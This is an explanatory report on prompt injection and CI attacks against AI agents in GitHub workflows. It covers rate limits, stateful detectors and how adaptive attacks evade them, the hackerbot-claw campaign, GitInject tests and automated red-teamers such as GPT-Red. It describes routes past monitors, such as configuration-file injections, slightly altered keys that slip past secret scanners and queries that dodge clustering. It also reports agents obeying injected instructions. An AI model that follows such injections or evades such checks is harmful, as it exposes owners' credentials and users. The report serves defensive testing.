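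The payloads targeted shell scripts, not AI models, so an AI agent that read the same post played no part in the attack. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and many workflows use one for simple steps. Some workflows paste the text of a new issue or comment straight into a shell script before it runs, so the shell treats a stranger's words as part of the script. In a workflow with this flaw, the hidden command would collect the job's environment variables, which are named values that often include tokens and keys, and try to send them to the attacker's server.

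Radware found evidence in the logs of real jobs that the command had run in two cases, though the real number may be higher. The researchers could not establish whether the attacker gained permission to change either repository, altered any code or reached its users. They informed all the maintainers, and most of the affected repositories have since been fixed or closed.

Nobody has documented a rehearsal in this campaign, but its counts are useful for judging limits. All 83 posts appeared within about 45 minutes, so a limit of one post an hour per account would have blocked nine and let 74 through. Limiting each repository to one post an hour from outsiders would have blocked 22, but the attacker would still have reached all 61 targets. The repository limit would also have blocked genuine users, since a busy project receives many reports in an hour.

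The attacker needed only one attempt per repository. A workflow either pastes outside text into a script or doesn't, so a command that fails once will usually fail again, and repeating it would have gained almost nothing. The attacker tried more repositories instead. If each of 61 repositories had, for illustration, a 2% chance of being vulnerable, the attacker would have a 71% chance of finding at least one that was. Limiting attempts within each repository would not reduce that chance.

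Radware's Gabi Nakibly similarly concluded that the only defence is workflow code that is immune to the flaw, according to *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub; 61 atingidos em 1 hora* (2026), a Brazilian news report from Jornal 24 Horas.

An attacker could follow the same pattern with prompt injection by perfecting a text against a popular workflow template, then sending it once to each project that uses the template. Each repository's owner would see only one post from one account. No published report describes such a campaign.

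#### The supply of accounts

Per-account limits also depend on accounts being scarce. *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, checking whether the hijacked accounts could write to them. The attacker then planted a credential-stealing program in some of the repositories, and it ran in at least 1,806. This campaign didn't use prompt injection either, but each account opened only about 13 test requests on average.

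Hijacked accounts also weaken limits that apply only to newcomers. These limits are attractive because they rarely inconvenience regular contributors, but they also exempt an attacker who has hijacked an account with years of real work behind it.

Some attacks on AI agents need only one account and one message. In August 2026, Novee Security presented attacks on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in their default configurations. The Hacker News' *Claude Code and Gemini CLI Flaws* (2026) reports that one issue, from an account with no special rights, was enough to run code on the runners behind Anthropic's and Google's own repositories. On OpenAI's, one issue was enough to take over the agent's next run. A limit of one issue per account would not have stopped any of these attacks. The two flaws that received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities have been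 patched.

### What limits still do

A limit on the total number of runs caps the owner's bill. If a run can cost at most 50 cents and the workflow starts at most 100 times a day, strangers can't make the owner spend more than $50 a day. The limit has to cover all accounts together, because with a per-account limit an attacker with 74 accounts gets 74 times as many runs. But an attacker can use up the day's runs and leave genuine users without the agent. For an agent that labels issues, this is a minor problem as long as the remaining issues wait for a maintainer or for the next day.

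Limits can also contain damage if the attacker has to work through the agent. If an injection makes an agent post unwanted comments, the agent can't post more than the limit allows. But an attacker who steals a token can use it elsewhere. Someone published the unauthorised version of Cline on npm almost three weeks after the injected issue, and no limit on the triage agent would have applied there.

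A cap on attempts slows attackers who experiment on the live agent. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the cap is five a day, an attacker with one account needs a week to reach even odds. An attacker with seven accounts needs only a day, unless the cap covers all outsiders combined. The delay helps only if a maintainer acts during it, and nobody did during the days of test issues at Cline. An owner can therefore set the workflow to hold any request over the limit until a maintainer has looked at it, instead of silently dropping it or running it the next morning.

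The limit should depend mainly on what genuine users need. Few people report more than two or three faults to the same project in a day, so a daily limit of five reports per account would rarely affect genuine users. A much lower limit would add little protection against a prepared attacker and would give other attackers a stronger reason to rehearse.

The vendor of a commercial model can count attempts that the agent's owner never receives. An attacker who tests 200 texts ten times each on a copy of the agent sends the vendor 2,000 requests, and if they all come from one account, the vendor can slow them down or examine them. But a developer testing a new product may send just as many, so the number alone doesn't reveal an attacker. Limits low enough to prevent rehearsal would also block much of the vendor's ordinary business, and they would do little against attackers who use resellers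 or downloaded models.

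## Judging anomaly detection and finding signs of a rehearsal

Anomaly detection examines the content or effects of requests, whereas a rate limit only counts them. A detector can monitor single inputs, a series of inputs (stateful detection) or the agent's behaviour, meaning the tools it calls, the servers it contacts and how its jobs end.

Rehearsal most weakens detectors that monitor inputs. Attackers find it harder to disguise the agent's behaviour, because a successful attack must make the agent do something its owner did not intend.

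### Stateful detection in image recognition

Stateful detection began with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, yet the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the labels has to find such an alteration by trial and error, and each picture differs very little from the one before. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting this search instead of trying to recognise the final altered picture.

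Their detector stores each user's recent pictures and converts each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike. For each new picture, it finds the closest stored ones and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the service can close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm. They judged the detector by how many accounts an attacker would have to open before finding a picture that worked.

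Chen and colleagues also stated that the method "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", which an attacker prepares without sending the service anything. For example, the attacker can rehearse on a copy by training a substitute classifier and finding an altered picture that fools it, then submit only that picture to the real service. The researchers suggested adding a separate defence that makes the service's own classifier harder to fool.

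Researchers later attacked the detectors themselves. Keeping a separate history for each account fails against someone who opens many accounts, so a later design, Blacklight, compared every new picture with those of all users. Its inventors reported that no attack they tried succeeded. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that an attacker can learn something from every rejection about how similar two pictures must be to trigger the alarm. Their attack learned this from early rejections and kept later pictures just different enough to avoid detection. It succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of four stateful defences, the best of which had previously held attackers' success rate close to 0%.

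An owner can make this kind of learning harder by delaying the visible outcome. Chen and colleagues suggested closing an account only after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker would not know which query had triggered the alarm. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a later paper on the image detectors, considers attackers who mix harmless queries into the series or split it across several accounts.

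### Versions for language models

Text is harder to compare than pictures. An attacker can make the same request in different words, and many innocent people send a language model similar requests. A detector therefore has to compare meanings and then decide whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a detector for companies that supply AI agents. It is meant to catch attackers who split a harmful task across many accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with earlier ones of similar meaning from any account. When a group has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

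In simulated traffic, this system caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors and caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as the researchers added more innocent traffic. During two months of testing by people with full access to the monitor, the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same text across accounts.

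In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) then tested the same design against automated attacks that repeatedly revise a text until a filter lets it through. Two such attacks succeeded for 77% and 80% of harmful requests when the filter judged each request alone. Stateful detection reduced those rates to 0% and 9%.

The researchers then adapted the attacks to the detector, and success rates rose as high as 100%. Some attacks kept their requests too different in meaning to form a group, while others let the group form but misled the model that read it. In both cases the attacker in effect rehearsed against the detector itself, using a substitute for part of it. The first approach still worked at least 89% of the time when the attacker measured similarity with a different model from the defender's, so an owner gains little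 by keeping the similarity model secret.

A third attack made the detector block ordinary users' requests. The attacker mixed harmful requests with innocent questions on one topic, and the detector then blocked the whole topic. Only 250 such requests raised the refusal rate for innocent requests by 5.2 percentage points. An attacker could do the same to a maintainer whose detector automatically closes every issue that resembles a suspicious one.

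These experiments concerned users trying to jailbreak a chatbot, and the attackers needed far more attempts than a GitHub agent would normally receive. One attack had a budget of 9,600 queries for each harmful request and the other 250,000. An attacker could send that many queries to a model vendor, but they would be conspicuous in one project's issues even without a detector.

Vendors face a further difficulty if they can't tell which accounts belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who send parts of a harmful task from unconnected accounts and combine the answers elsewhere. They proved that if the vendor may wrongly block only a small share of innocent requests, an attacker who can retry enough times is almost certain to succeed. In their tests on unfamiliar kinds of task, attackers succeeded on the first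 attempt at least 99% of the time. They conclude that vendors need other evidence, such as reliable links between accounts, or a cost for opening new ones.

### When the failures happen elsewhere

The detector in Sabolić and colleagues' main experiment doesn't examine a group until it contains five requests. If an attacker needs 40 versions of an issue to find one that works and posts them all on the live target, the fifth triggers an examination. If the attacker instead tries the first 39 on a private copy and posts only the fortieth on the live target, the detector there has a group of one, which it never examines.

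Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a rehearsed issue and a lucky first attempt look identical in the owner's records. Sun and colleagues' proof relies on a similar argument, that a service receives the same requests whether or not somebody combines its answers elsewhere.

A stateful detector can still help after an imperfect rehearsal. If the attack fails because the copy differed from the live target, the attacker may start experimenting on the live target, as happened for several days at Cline. If someone sends the same rehearsed text to many projects, GitHub or a vendor could also detect the repetition, which no single project owner can see. Brown and colleagues' experience with reused jailbreaks suggests that such repetition is a useful signal, though they did not test it on issues or pull requests.

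### Filters that attackers can test in private

Some owners use a filter that judges each input alone, so it doesn't need a series of inputs to work. But an attacker who can install the same filter can revise a text privately until it passes. Several safety filters, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, are models that anyone can download. An attacker who runs one locally sends nothing to the owner or the filter's developer.

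Criminals have long tested malicious software against antivirus programs in this way. From at least 2009 until 2016, a service called Scan4You told paying customers which antivirus products would detect their files. Legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with antivirus companies and tell their users so, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Scan4You promised not to share them, so a failed test did not help antivirus companies improve their products.

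One Scan4You customer tested software later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from an American retailer's shops. The developer of Citadel, a program that infected more than 11 million computers, connected Scan4You to the kit for building Citadel, so users could check a new version without visiting the Scan4You website. Similar services continued after Scan4You ended. The U.S. Department of Justice reports in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four websites in May 2025 that offered criminals similar checks and tools for disguising malicious software.

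Scan4You's tests were less private than it promised. Its customers could also check whether security companies had marked a web address as dangerous, and Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* reports that the company could track those checks in its own systems. A vendor can get a similar record of rehearsals from a filter that runs on its servers, but not from one that is downloaded. A downloaded filter may be cheaper, though, and it keeps users' text from the vendor.

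Antivirus programs remain useful against malware that nobody has tested against them, and the same should be true of prompt injection filters. Updating a filter can also invalidate an attacker's earlier tests. But a public filter that stops 99% of known attacks may stop a smaller share of those that attackers have revised to get past it.

### Hackerbot-claw experimented in public

The account hackerbot-claw contrasts with a private rehearsal because it attacked live repositories. It appeared on GitHub on 20 February 2026 and described itself as an autonomous security researcher running on Claude Opus 4.5. It looked for workflows with known weaknesses, and most of its attacks tried to make an automated job run the attacker's code and did not involve prompt injection. Its repeated attempts on awesome-go might have triggered a limit.

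| Repository | What the account used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Code in pull requests | The code ran and stole a token that could change the repository |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Code in a pull request | The attacker stole a token and took over the repository |
| Akri, a cloud software project | Code in a pull request | The code ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Text in a file name | The code ran and added a harmless commit on a new branch |
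| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Text in a branch name | The code probably ran |
| RustPython | Text in a branch name | The job began to run the command, which failed |
| ambient-code/platform | Two prompt injections in pull requests | The AI reviewer refused both |
| Datadog's datadog-agent | Two prompt injections in issues | The AI triage agent refused both |

Trivy suffered the worst damage. The attacker made its repository private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious editor extension under the name of Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) found that the extension tried to start AI coding agents on developers' computers and have them collect credentials.

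#### Why the counts differ

Reports of the campaign give six, seven or nine targets. Cohen, of Pillar Security, counted six on 3 March and left out RustPython, which the account had attacked the day before. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for StepSecurity, lists seven, including RustPython. Neither count includes datadog-agent, although Cohen mentions the issues there and treats them as reconnaissance.

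In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories and six organisations. The Datadog team names eight of the repositories, including datadog-agent. Those eight have seven owners, which fits the count of six organisations if awesome-go belongs to an individual.

Sharma also gives three different counts of successful attacks: at least four, five, and at least six. This is probably because the standard of proof varies. Code certainly ran in four of the repositories. Including Microsoft's repository brings the count to five, and including the partial execution at RustPython brings it to six.

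#### What Datadog's detector caught

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week. It checks them with BewAIre, a system that uses language models to classify each change as harmless or malicious. At 05:26:25 UTC on 27 February, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request against datadog-iac-scanner. BewAIre's alert reached Datadog's security team 33 seconds later.

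The attacker's command had started 16 seconds before the alert, but it failed. Eighteen minutes after the first attempt, the attacker opened a revised pull request, and this time the command worked. BewAIre flagged that request too. The code then used the job's permissions to add a harmless commit on a new branch. Datadog's rules prevented it from changing the main branch or the version tags, and the team found that no critical secrets had been at risk. Datadog merged a fix that afternoon.

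BewAIre detected both attempts but did not stop either, because the job did not wait for its result. The failed first attempt gave Datadog 18 minutes' warning. An attacker who had corrected the file name on a private copy would have succeeded on the first attempt, and the first alert would have arrived after the command had run.

The attempts on awesome-go gave more warning. Sharma calls the first four of its six pull requests there failures, while Cohen sees them as quick probes to find out which jobs would respond. Either way, a stateful detector could have compared them before the token theft that evening.

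#### How Claude recognised the injections

At ambient-code/platform, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed pull requests. Hackerbot-claw replaced the project's instruction file for Claude, which the agent loads as trusted material, with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change and post a false approval. Claude compared the file with the rest of the pull request, recognised the manipulation and posted a warning within 82 seconds. Twelve minutes later, hackerbot-claw tried again with instructions that resembled ordinary project policy, and Claude refused those too.

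The two injections at datadog-agent also failed. They referred to specific defensive instructions in the triage agent's prompt, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow. That is evidence of preparation, but the reports don't show that anyone had tested the injections on a copy of the workflow.

Four refusals are weak evidence that these agents would resist a rehearsed text. Even if each injection had an independent 50% chance of working, all four would fail about 6% of the time. Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held, but the reviewer also had no permission to write files or save changes. The injected instructions could not have fully succeeded even if Claude had followed them.

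### Signs that remain after a rehearsal

An attacker can rehearse the wording of an issue until it looks ordinary, but the attack still has to make the agent do something. If a triage agent only reads issues and applies labels, an attempt to install software or open a file of credentials is suspicious however ordinary the issue looks. Unusual actions are harder to spot when an agent has many duties. Cline's triage agent had permission to run shell commands, so an alarm for forbidden tools would not have gone off when it installed a package. A record of what the agent had done on earlier issues might have shown that the installation was unusual.

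Unexpected network connections are another sign. Sharma writes that every attack in hackerbot-claw's campaign depended on contacting the same outside address, and StepSecurity sells a tool that blocks such connections. But an injected agent can send stolen data through a service it normally uses. In the Comment and Control attacks, the agents wrote credentials to GitHub. Cohen describes a later version of the malicious Trivy extension that told AI agents to upload their findings through the developer's own GitHub account. Those uploads would look like ordinary traffic.

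The timing and outcome of a job can also reveal an attack. In Microsoft's repository, a step that should take milliseconds lasted more than two and a half minutes. A quality check at awesome-go ran for more than five minutes. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends that projects watch for unusual workflow triggers, unexpected use of tokens and commits by automated accounts. The last two signs matter when an attacker steals a token and uses it later, because the agent's job may already have ended normally.

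#### The failures in Cline's nightly jobs

Khan noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly jobs from outside the project, which shows how much an attentive person can learn from job records. Each job began by downloading the project's code and ended by cleaning up after that step. In the failed jobs, the cleanup stopped without printing anything, which almost never happens in a legitimate job. The stored files that those jobs had loaded were also missing software packages they should have contained.

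The injection had worked every time on Khan's mirror, so a detector that flagged only failed injections might have found nothing. The failures occurred later in the attack, in a different job that did not run an AI agent. Owners therefore have to monitor every job that shares files or credentials with the agent's job.

A better rehearsal can remove signs such as job failures. If the attacker had tested the later stage on a complete copy of the nightly workflow, the cleanup might have finished normally.

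Some useful evidence is in places an owner might not look. The workflow at ambient-code/platform hid Claude's full output from the job log, but a separate job summary preserved Claude's reasoning and every tool call. The log also contained a warning that the workflow had let an outsider bypass the usual permission check.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large project receives 10,000 issues a month, of which two are attacks. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 100 of the 9,998 harmless issues. If it also catches both attacks, the maintainers get about 102 alarms, of which about 2% are real. Checking them at five minutes each takes eight and a half hours a month.

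The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is:

share = (a × d) / (a × d + h × f)

Here, a is the number of attacks, d is the proportion the detector catches, h is the number of harmless issues, and f is the false-alarm rate. The table uses the same two attacks and assumes the detector catches both.

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
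|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Chen and colleagues' threshold for pictures | 10 | 17% |
| 0.35% | Sabolić and colleagues' filter for single requests | 35 | 5% |
| 1% | The example above | 100 | 2% |
| 3.5% | Sabolić and colleagues' stateful detector | 350 | 0.6% |

The published rates come from tests on pictures and chat messages, so a detector for issues could do better or worse. Stateful detection can block more innocent requests than a simpler filter, and it blocked ten times as many in an experiment that tested both.

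Rehearsal makes these figures worse because it lowers d and leaves f unchanged. If attackers have practised against the filter and it now catches only one attack in five, the maintainers still check about 100 false alarms a month but find a real attack only about once every two and a half months. After several weeks of false alarms, the maintainers may stop checking carefully.

Most projects may also receive fewer than two attacks a month. At the average rate in Nakibly and Babo's census, a project with 10,000 new issues, pull requests and comments a month would receive one hidden injection about every 27 years. The average includes many projects that run no agent, and the census missed injections in visible text, so a popular project with a public agent should expect more. But the owner of a small project could check false alarms for years without finding an attack.

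Maintainers can reduce the work by combining different signs. They can check every unusual tool call, starting with jobs whose issue the filter also flagged. If one harmless job in 1,000 makes an unusual tool call, that means about ten checks a month in this example. If those calls are also unrelated to the filter's flags, both alarms will coincide for a harmless issue about once in ten months. Checking only the jobs that raise both alarms would miss an attack that had passed the filter.

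### Traces outside the target

An owner who suspects a rehearsal can look for evidence beyond the repository. Bargury reconstructed the attack on Cline partly from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. The archive contained the text of the deleted issue, a record of the attacker's fork being created, and further test issues. Such an archive can show which account did something in public and when, but not trials in a private repository or what happened inside a job. Bargury also couldn't recover several scripts that the attacker had kept in gists (small files shared through GitHub) and then deleted.

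GitHub may keep some records after an account disappears. When Hamsen and colleagues wrote about hackerbot-claw, its profile was gone, but a GitHub API still returned its activity log. They also found an archived copy. Such records may not stay available, so it is worth saving them as soon as an incident comes to light.

Commits that survive a deleted fork, as in the tj-actions case, show exactly what code the attacker wrote and sometimes how it changed between versions, but not whether it ran. Finding them can be difficult. Gil and colleagues warn that a commit is untraceable without its exact identifier, a long string of letters and digits. They add that the audit logs of GitHub's free plan do not record changes to version tags.

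Watching for new forks has gaps too. Hackerbot-claw made its fork of Trivy from a third party's copy instead of the original repository. Cohen suggests this may have been to avoid notifying Trivy's maintainers.

Model vendors may have the best evidence of a private rehearsal. A vendor that keeps the requests from a copied agent can compare their text, the model's replies and its tool calls, including those from failed attempts. Brown and colleagues describe how Anthropic uncovered a campaign against about 30 organisations by joining evidence from separate sessions, even though the attackers had divided their work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code.

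A vendor may not keep records of requests for long, and a request from a copied agent can look the same as one from the project's own developers. The target's owner can't search other customers' requests, but can send the injected text to the vendor and ask it to look for earlier versions. Even a match would not prove who carried out the final attack. In the Cline case, a search for the wording would probably have led to Khan, who wrote it, rather than to the person who copied it.

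### Why a tester's intent is hard to read

Researchers and attackers leave much the same traces because both need to find out whether an attack works. While testing Cline's flaw, Khan used a second GitHub account to make a fork containing code to send out credentials. His public mirror belonged to a third account, with a name made mostly of digits. Bargury could tell these accounts from the attacker's only after Khan confirmed they were his. A maintainer who found them in January could reasonably have thought an attack was under way.

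Defenders can also mistake an attacker for a harmless researcher, because an account's harmless first action is poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Hackerbot-claw called itself a researcher and left only a harmless commit at Datadog, but it stole a token from awesome-go and seriously damaged Trivy. Cohen concludes that a person was directing the AI and that its "autonomous" identity was partly a cover.

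A private report to the maintainers before or soon after the tests, such as the one Khan sent to Cline, would be stronger evidence of good intent. The absence of a report proves little, since a researcher may still be checking the result or may have written to an address nobody reads. Intent is also harder to judge in test repositories that invite attacks. In New Relic's test repository, Bargury found three people trying similar attacks and thought all of them were probably looking for rewards.

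Public attempts can help defenders even when nobody learns who made them. Microsoft began its research into Claude Code's GitHub component after noticing prompt injections in public repositories, and that work led Anthropic to fix a flaw. If a stranger's text has made an agent run code, the agent's owner should replace every credential the code could have reached, without waiting to establish the stranger's intent.

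## Testing your own agent on a copy first

The owner of a public agent can rehearse attacks too. Unlike an outsider, the owner knows the settings that GitHub doesn't publish, can read every log, and can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. The owner builds a private copy, decides what would count as a failure, attacks the copy and fixes whatever fails. They rerun the same tests after the fix and after every later change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

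### Building the copy and defining failure

A useful copy runs the real workflow in a separate private repository, with the same agent software, model version, tools and permission settings. Its credentials should have the same names and locations as the real ones but give access to nothing, so that a test can reveal a leak without causing harm. The key for the AI model has to work, so the owner should create one just for testing, with a low spending limit.

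Testers should write down what counts as a failure before the first run, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. For a triage agent, the list might include any tool call beyond reading the issue and applying a label, and any output that contains a planted credential.

The check for leaked credentials must also detect altered versions of them. When Microsoft got Claude Code's GitHub component to reveal a key, the injected text had the model change the key slightly before writing it out, and GitHub's secret scanner missed it. A test that searched only for the exact key would have missed it too.

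If a review agent doesn't mention a planted security flaw, an injection may have stopped it from reporting the flaw, or it may have been unable to find it. Isbarov and colleagues told these apart by running the same pull request without the injection. Claude reported the flaw in that run, so the injection explained the omission.

The tests should also include ordinary work, because a defence that made the agent refuse every request would stop every injection but leave the agent useless. Isbarov and colleagues ran five harmless review tasks alongside the attacks each time they tried a new defence.

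### GitInject's tests on real GitHub jobs

Isbarov and colleagues' GitInject, published in June 2026 and later revised, is an open-source program that automates such tests. For each run, it creates a new repository, installs the workflow and its secrets, and submits the attack as an outsider would, for example in a pull request. GitHub then runs the actual job. When the job ends, GitInject checks GitHub for changes, such as a new comment that contains a token, and then deletes the repository.

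Reading the outcome from the repository avoids relying on the agent's own account, which a successful injection could falsify, or on a second model, which the same text might also mislead. The researchers used a model as judge only for misleading reviews, where success means the review omits something, and they checked each of those verdicts by hand.

They tested eleven named attacks in four classes: malicious configuration files, credential theft, manipulation of a reviewer's judgement, and attacks on availability, which run up the owner's bill. The five workflows used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so the team tried 23 combinations, each five times per model.

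| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Worked on at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a review miss a planted flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

At least one serious attack succeeded against each of the four providers' agents. But the researchers could steal the key for Google's model only because they had switched that workflow to the pull_request_target trigger, which gives workflows access to secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

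#### The route mattered more than the wording

Hackerbot-claw attacked ambient-code/platform through the project instructions file, which coding agents treat as guidance from the owner. An outsider can add or change such a file in a pull request, and some workflows load the outsider's version before the review starts.

Excluding attacks meant to run up the owner's bill, six of the nine models in the main comparison resisted every instruction in the text of an issue or pull request. But seven followed instructions in a configuration file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all four attacks in issues and pull requests but fell to both attacks in configuration files. An owner who had tested only issues and pull request descriptions would have wrongly concluded that this agent was safe.

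Newer models did not all resist the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the study, followed both configuration-file attacks.

The wording made no difference in a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had another model rewrite each of two attacks ten times for each route. All 20 versions in configuration files worked, and all 20 in pull request descriptions failed. A test plan should therefore cover every route by which outside text can reach the agent before adding more wordings for any one route.

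#### What simulated tests miss

Many tests of AI agents give the model simulated tools and record what it tries to do. Isbarov and colleagues compared three of these simulators with GitInject on the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In real jobs, the attack worked in 14 combinations and failed in 55.

| Simulator | Working attacks it missed (of 14) | Failed attacks it counted as working (of 55) | Agreement with real jobs |
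|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 80% |

The simulator missed attacks mainly because of how the platform handles credentials. The standard step that downloads a project's code can leave the job's access token in a settings file on the runner. A simulated shell has no such file, so a model that follows the injected instructions finds no token and the simulator records a failed attack. On a real runner, the same model obtains a working token.

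Simulators can also overstate the risk. Some real runners have a sandbox that hides secrets from the agent's commands or blocks connections to outside servers, so an attack that works with imitation tools fails there.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with real outcomes more often than AgentDojo did only because they predicted that every attack would fail. Overall agreement is a poor measure when most attacks fail.

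The researchers deliberately included many attacks that depend on details of the runner, and they note that none of the three simulators was designed to reproduce those details. These figures therefore don't measure simulators in general, and a simulator with those details added would do better.

Simulation is still useful for quick early tests. GitInject can rebuild the prompt that a workflow would send and test it directly on the model in under five seconds, while a live run typically takes one to two minutes. The simulation shows whether the model is likely to obey the instructions in a text, before a live run tests what the platform lets the agent do.

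#### Limits the researchers admit

GitInject confirms particular attacks and does not search for all possible ones. Its results apply only to the model versions and workflows the team tested, and some providers may have fixed the flaws since the team reported them.

The researchers calculate that, with only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

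Results may not carry over to other platforms either. The team tried two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. The configuration-file versions worked every time on both. An attempt to steal a token through a pull request description failed in all five tries on GitHub and GitLab but worked in all five on Hugging Face.

### How much testers should be allowed to see

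Microsoft's work on Claude Code's GitHub component suggests that testers should have full access to the agent, including its source code. An hour of automated probing without the source code found nothing useful, even with access to the runner. The researchers found the flaw after they supplied the code of the component and its underlying Anthropic library, and directed the analysis themselves.

The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, because the second stage added human guidance as well as the code. But an inconsistency like this in how two tools handle credentials is easier to find by reading code than by probing from outside.

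Internal testers should have the workflow files, the full prompt, the source code for the deployed version of each component, the decisions of any filters, and complete logs. A test without this information shows only how quickly an attacker with no inside knowledge would get in.

Microsoft's researchers also made sure that the relevant defence was active. Anthropic's component removes credentials from the environment of shell commands when people without write access can start the agent, so the researchers let such people start theirs. With a more restricted workflow, they might have attacked a version without that protection and learned little about the version that outsiders can start.

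### Why a list of known injections overstates safety

The easiest test is to run a published collection of injections against the agent, but the result can be misleading. Nasr and colleagues showed this in October 2025 by adapting their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

They used four methods. The first adjusts a text by calculating which changes make the desired output more likely, which requires access to the model's internals. The second uses reinforcement learning to train another model to write better attacks, based on how earlier ones scored. The third keeps a pool of texts and repeatedly has a model rewrite the most promising ones. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

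Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the adapted attacks. Spotlighting marks outside text, and another method repeats the user's request. AgentDojo's built-in attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still let 71% of the adapted attacks through.

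Testing an agent against a fixed list of attack texts overstates its safety, because developers may have trained or tuned its defence on the same texts. The list also lacks texts adapted to that agent, which an attacker with a copy can produce by changing a text until it works.

People did better than the automated search in these experiments. In the subset of cases that both attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. An owner with little money for testing could therefore start by asking someone who knows the agent to spend a few days trying to break it.

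The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. They also placed no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. Many attackers will put in less effort, though one who targets a popular workflow template has reason to put in more.

A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking whether old weaknesses have returned. Owners should save every attack that has ever worked on their agent and run the whole set after each change.

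### Automated attackers at the AI companies

The large AI companies now build models that attack their own agents. In a May 2025 paper on defending Gemini, Google DeepMind described such a programme, which continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the model. Google researchers also took part in Nasr and colleagues' study, whose attacks got past Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, more than 90% of the time.

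OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker used to test its browser agent. The attacker writes an injection, sends it to a simulator and receives a full record of what the agent would have done, including reasoning that outsiders can't see. It revises the injection several times before choosing a final version. In one demonstration, an email planted by the attacker made the agent send a resignation letter when its user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent on the successful attacks and released the new version to all users, but it gave no success rates.

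Its successor, GPT-Red, trained against several defending models at once. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI reports testing it against GPT-5.1 in a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and human testers found one in 13%. In Nasr and colleagues' study, humans had done better than automated attacks. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts GPT-Red and the human testers each had.

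#### A complete rehearsal, from copy to live target

GPT-Red also carried out the full sequence that nobody has documented in a real prompt injection attack. An AI agent made by Andon Labs ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent that closely resembled it, watching which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

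This is one case, and OpenAI doesn't report how many live attempts the attack took. But it shows that an attacker can rehearse on an imperfect copy and still succeed against a working agent. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested by July 2026.

#### Results against familiar and unfamiliar attackers

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the three GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results of OpenAI's own indirect injection tests. Anthropic tested the same models on attacks that people had written for Gray Swan's competitions, and published the results in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The models ranked in opposite order on the two tests.

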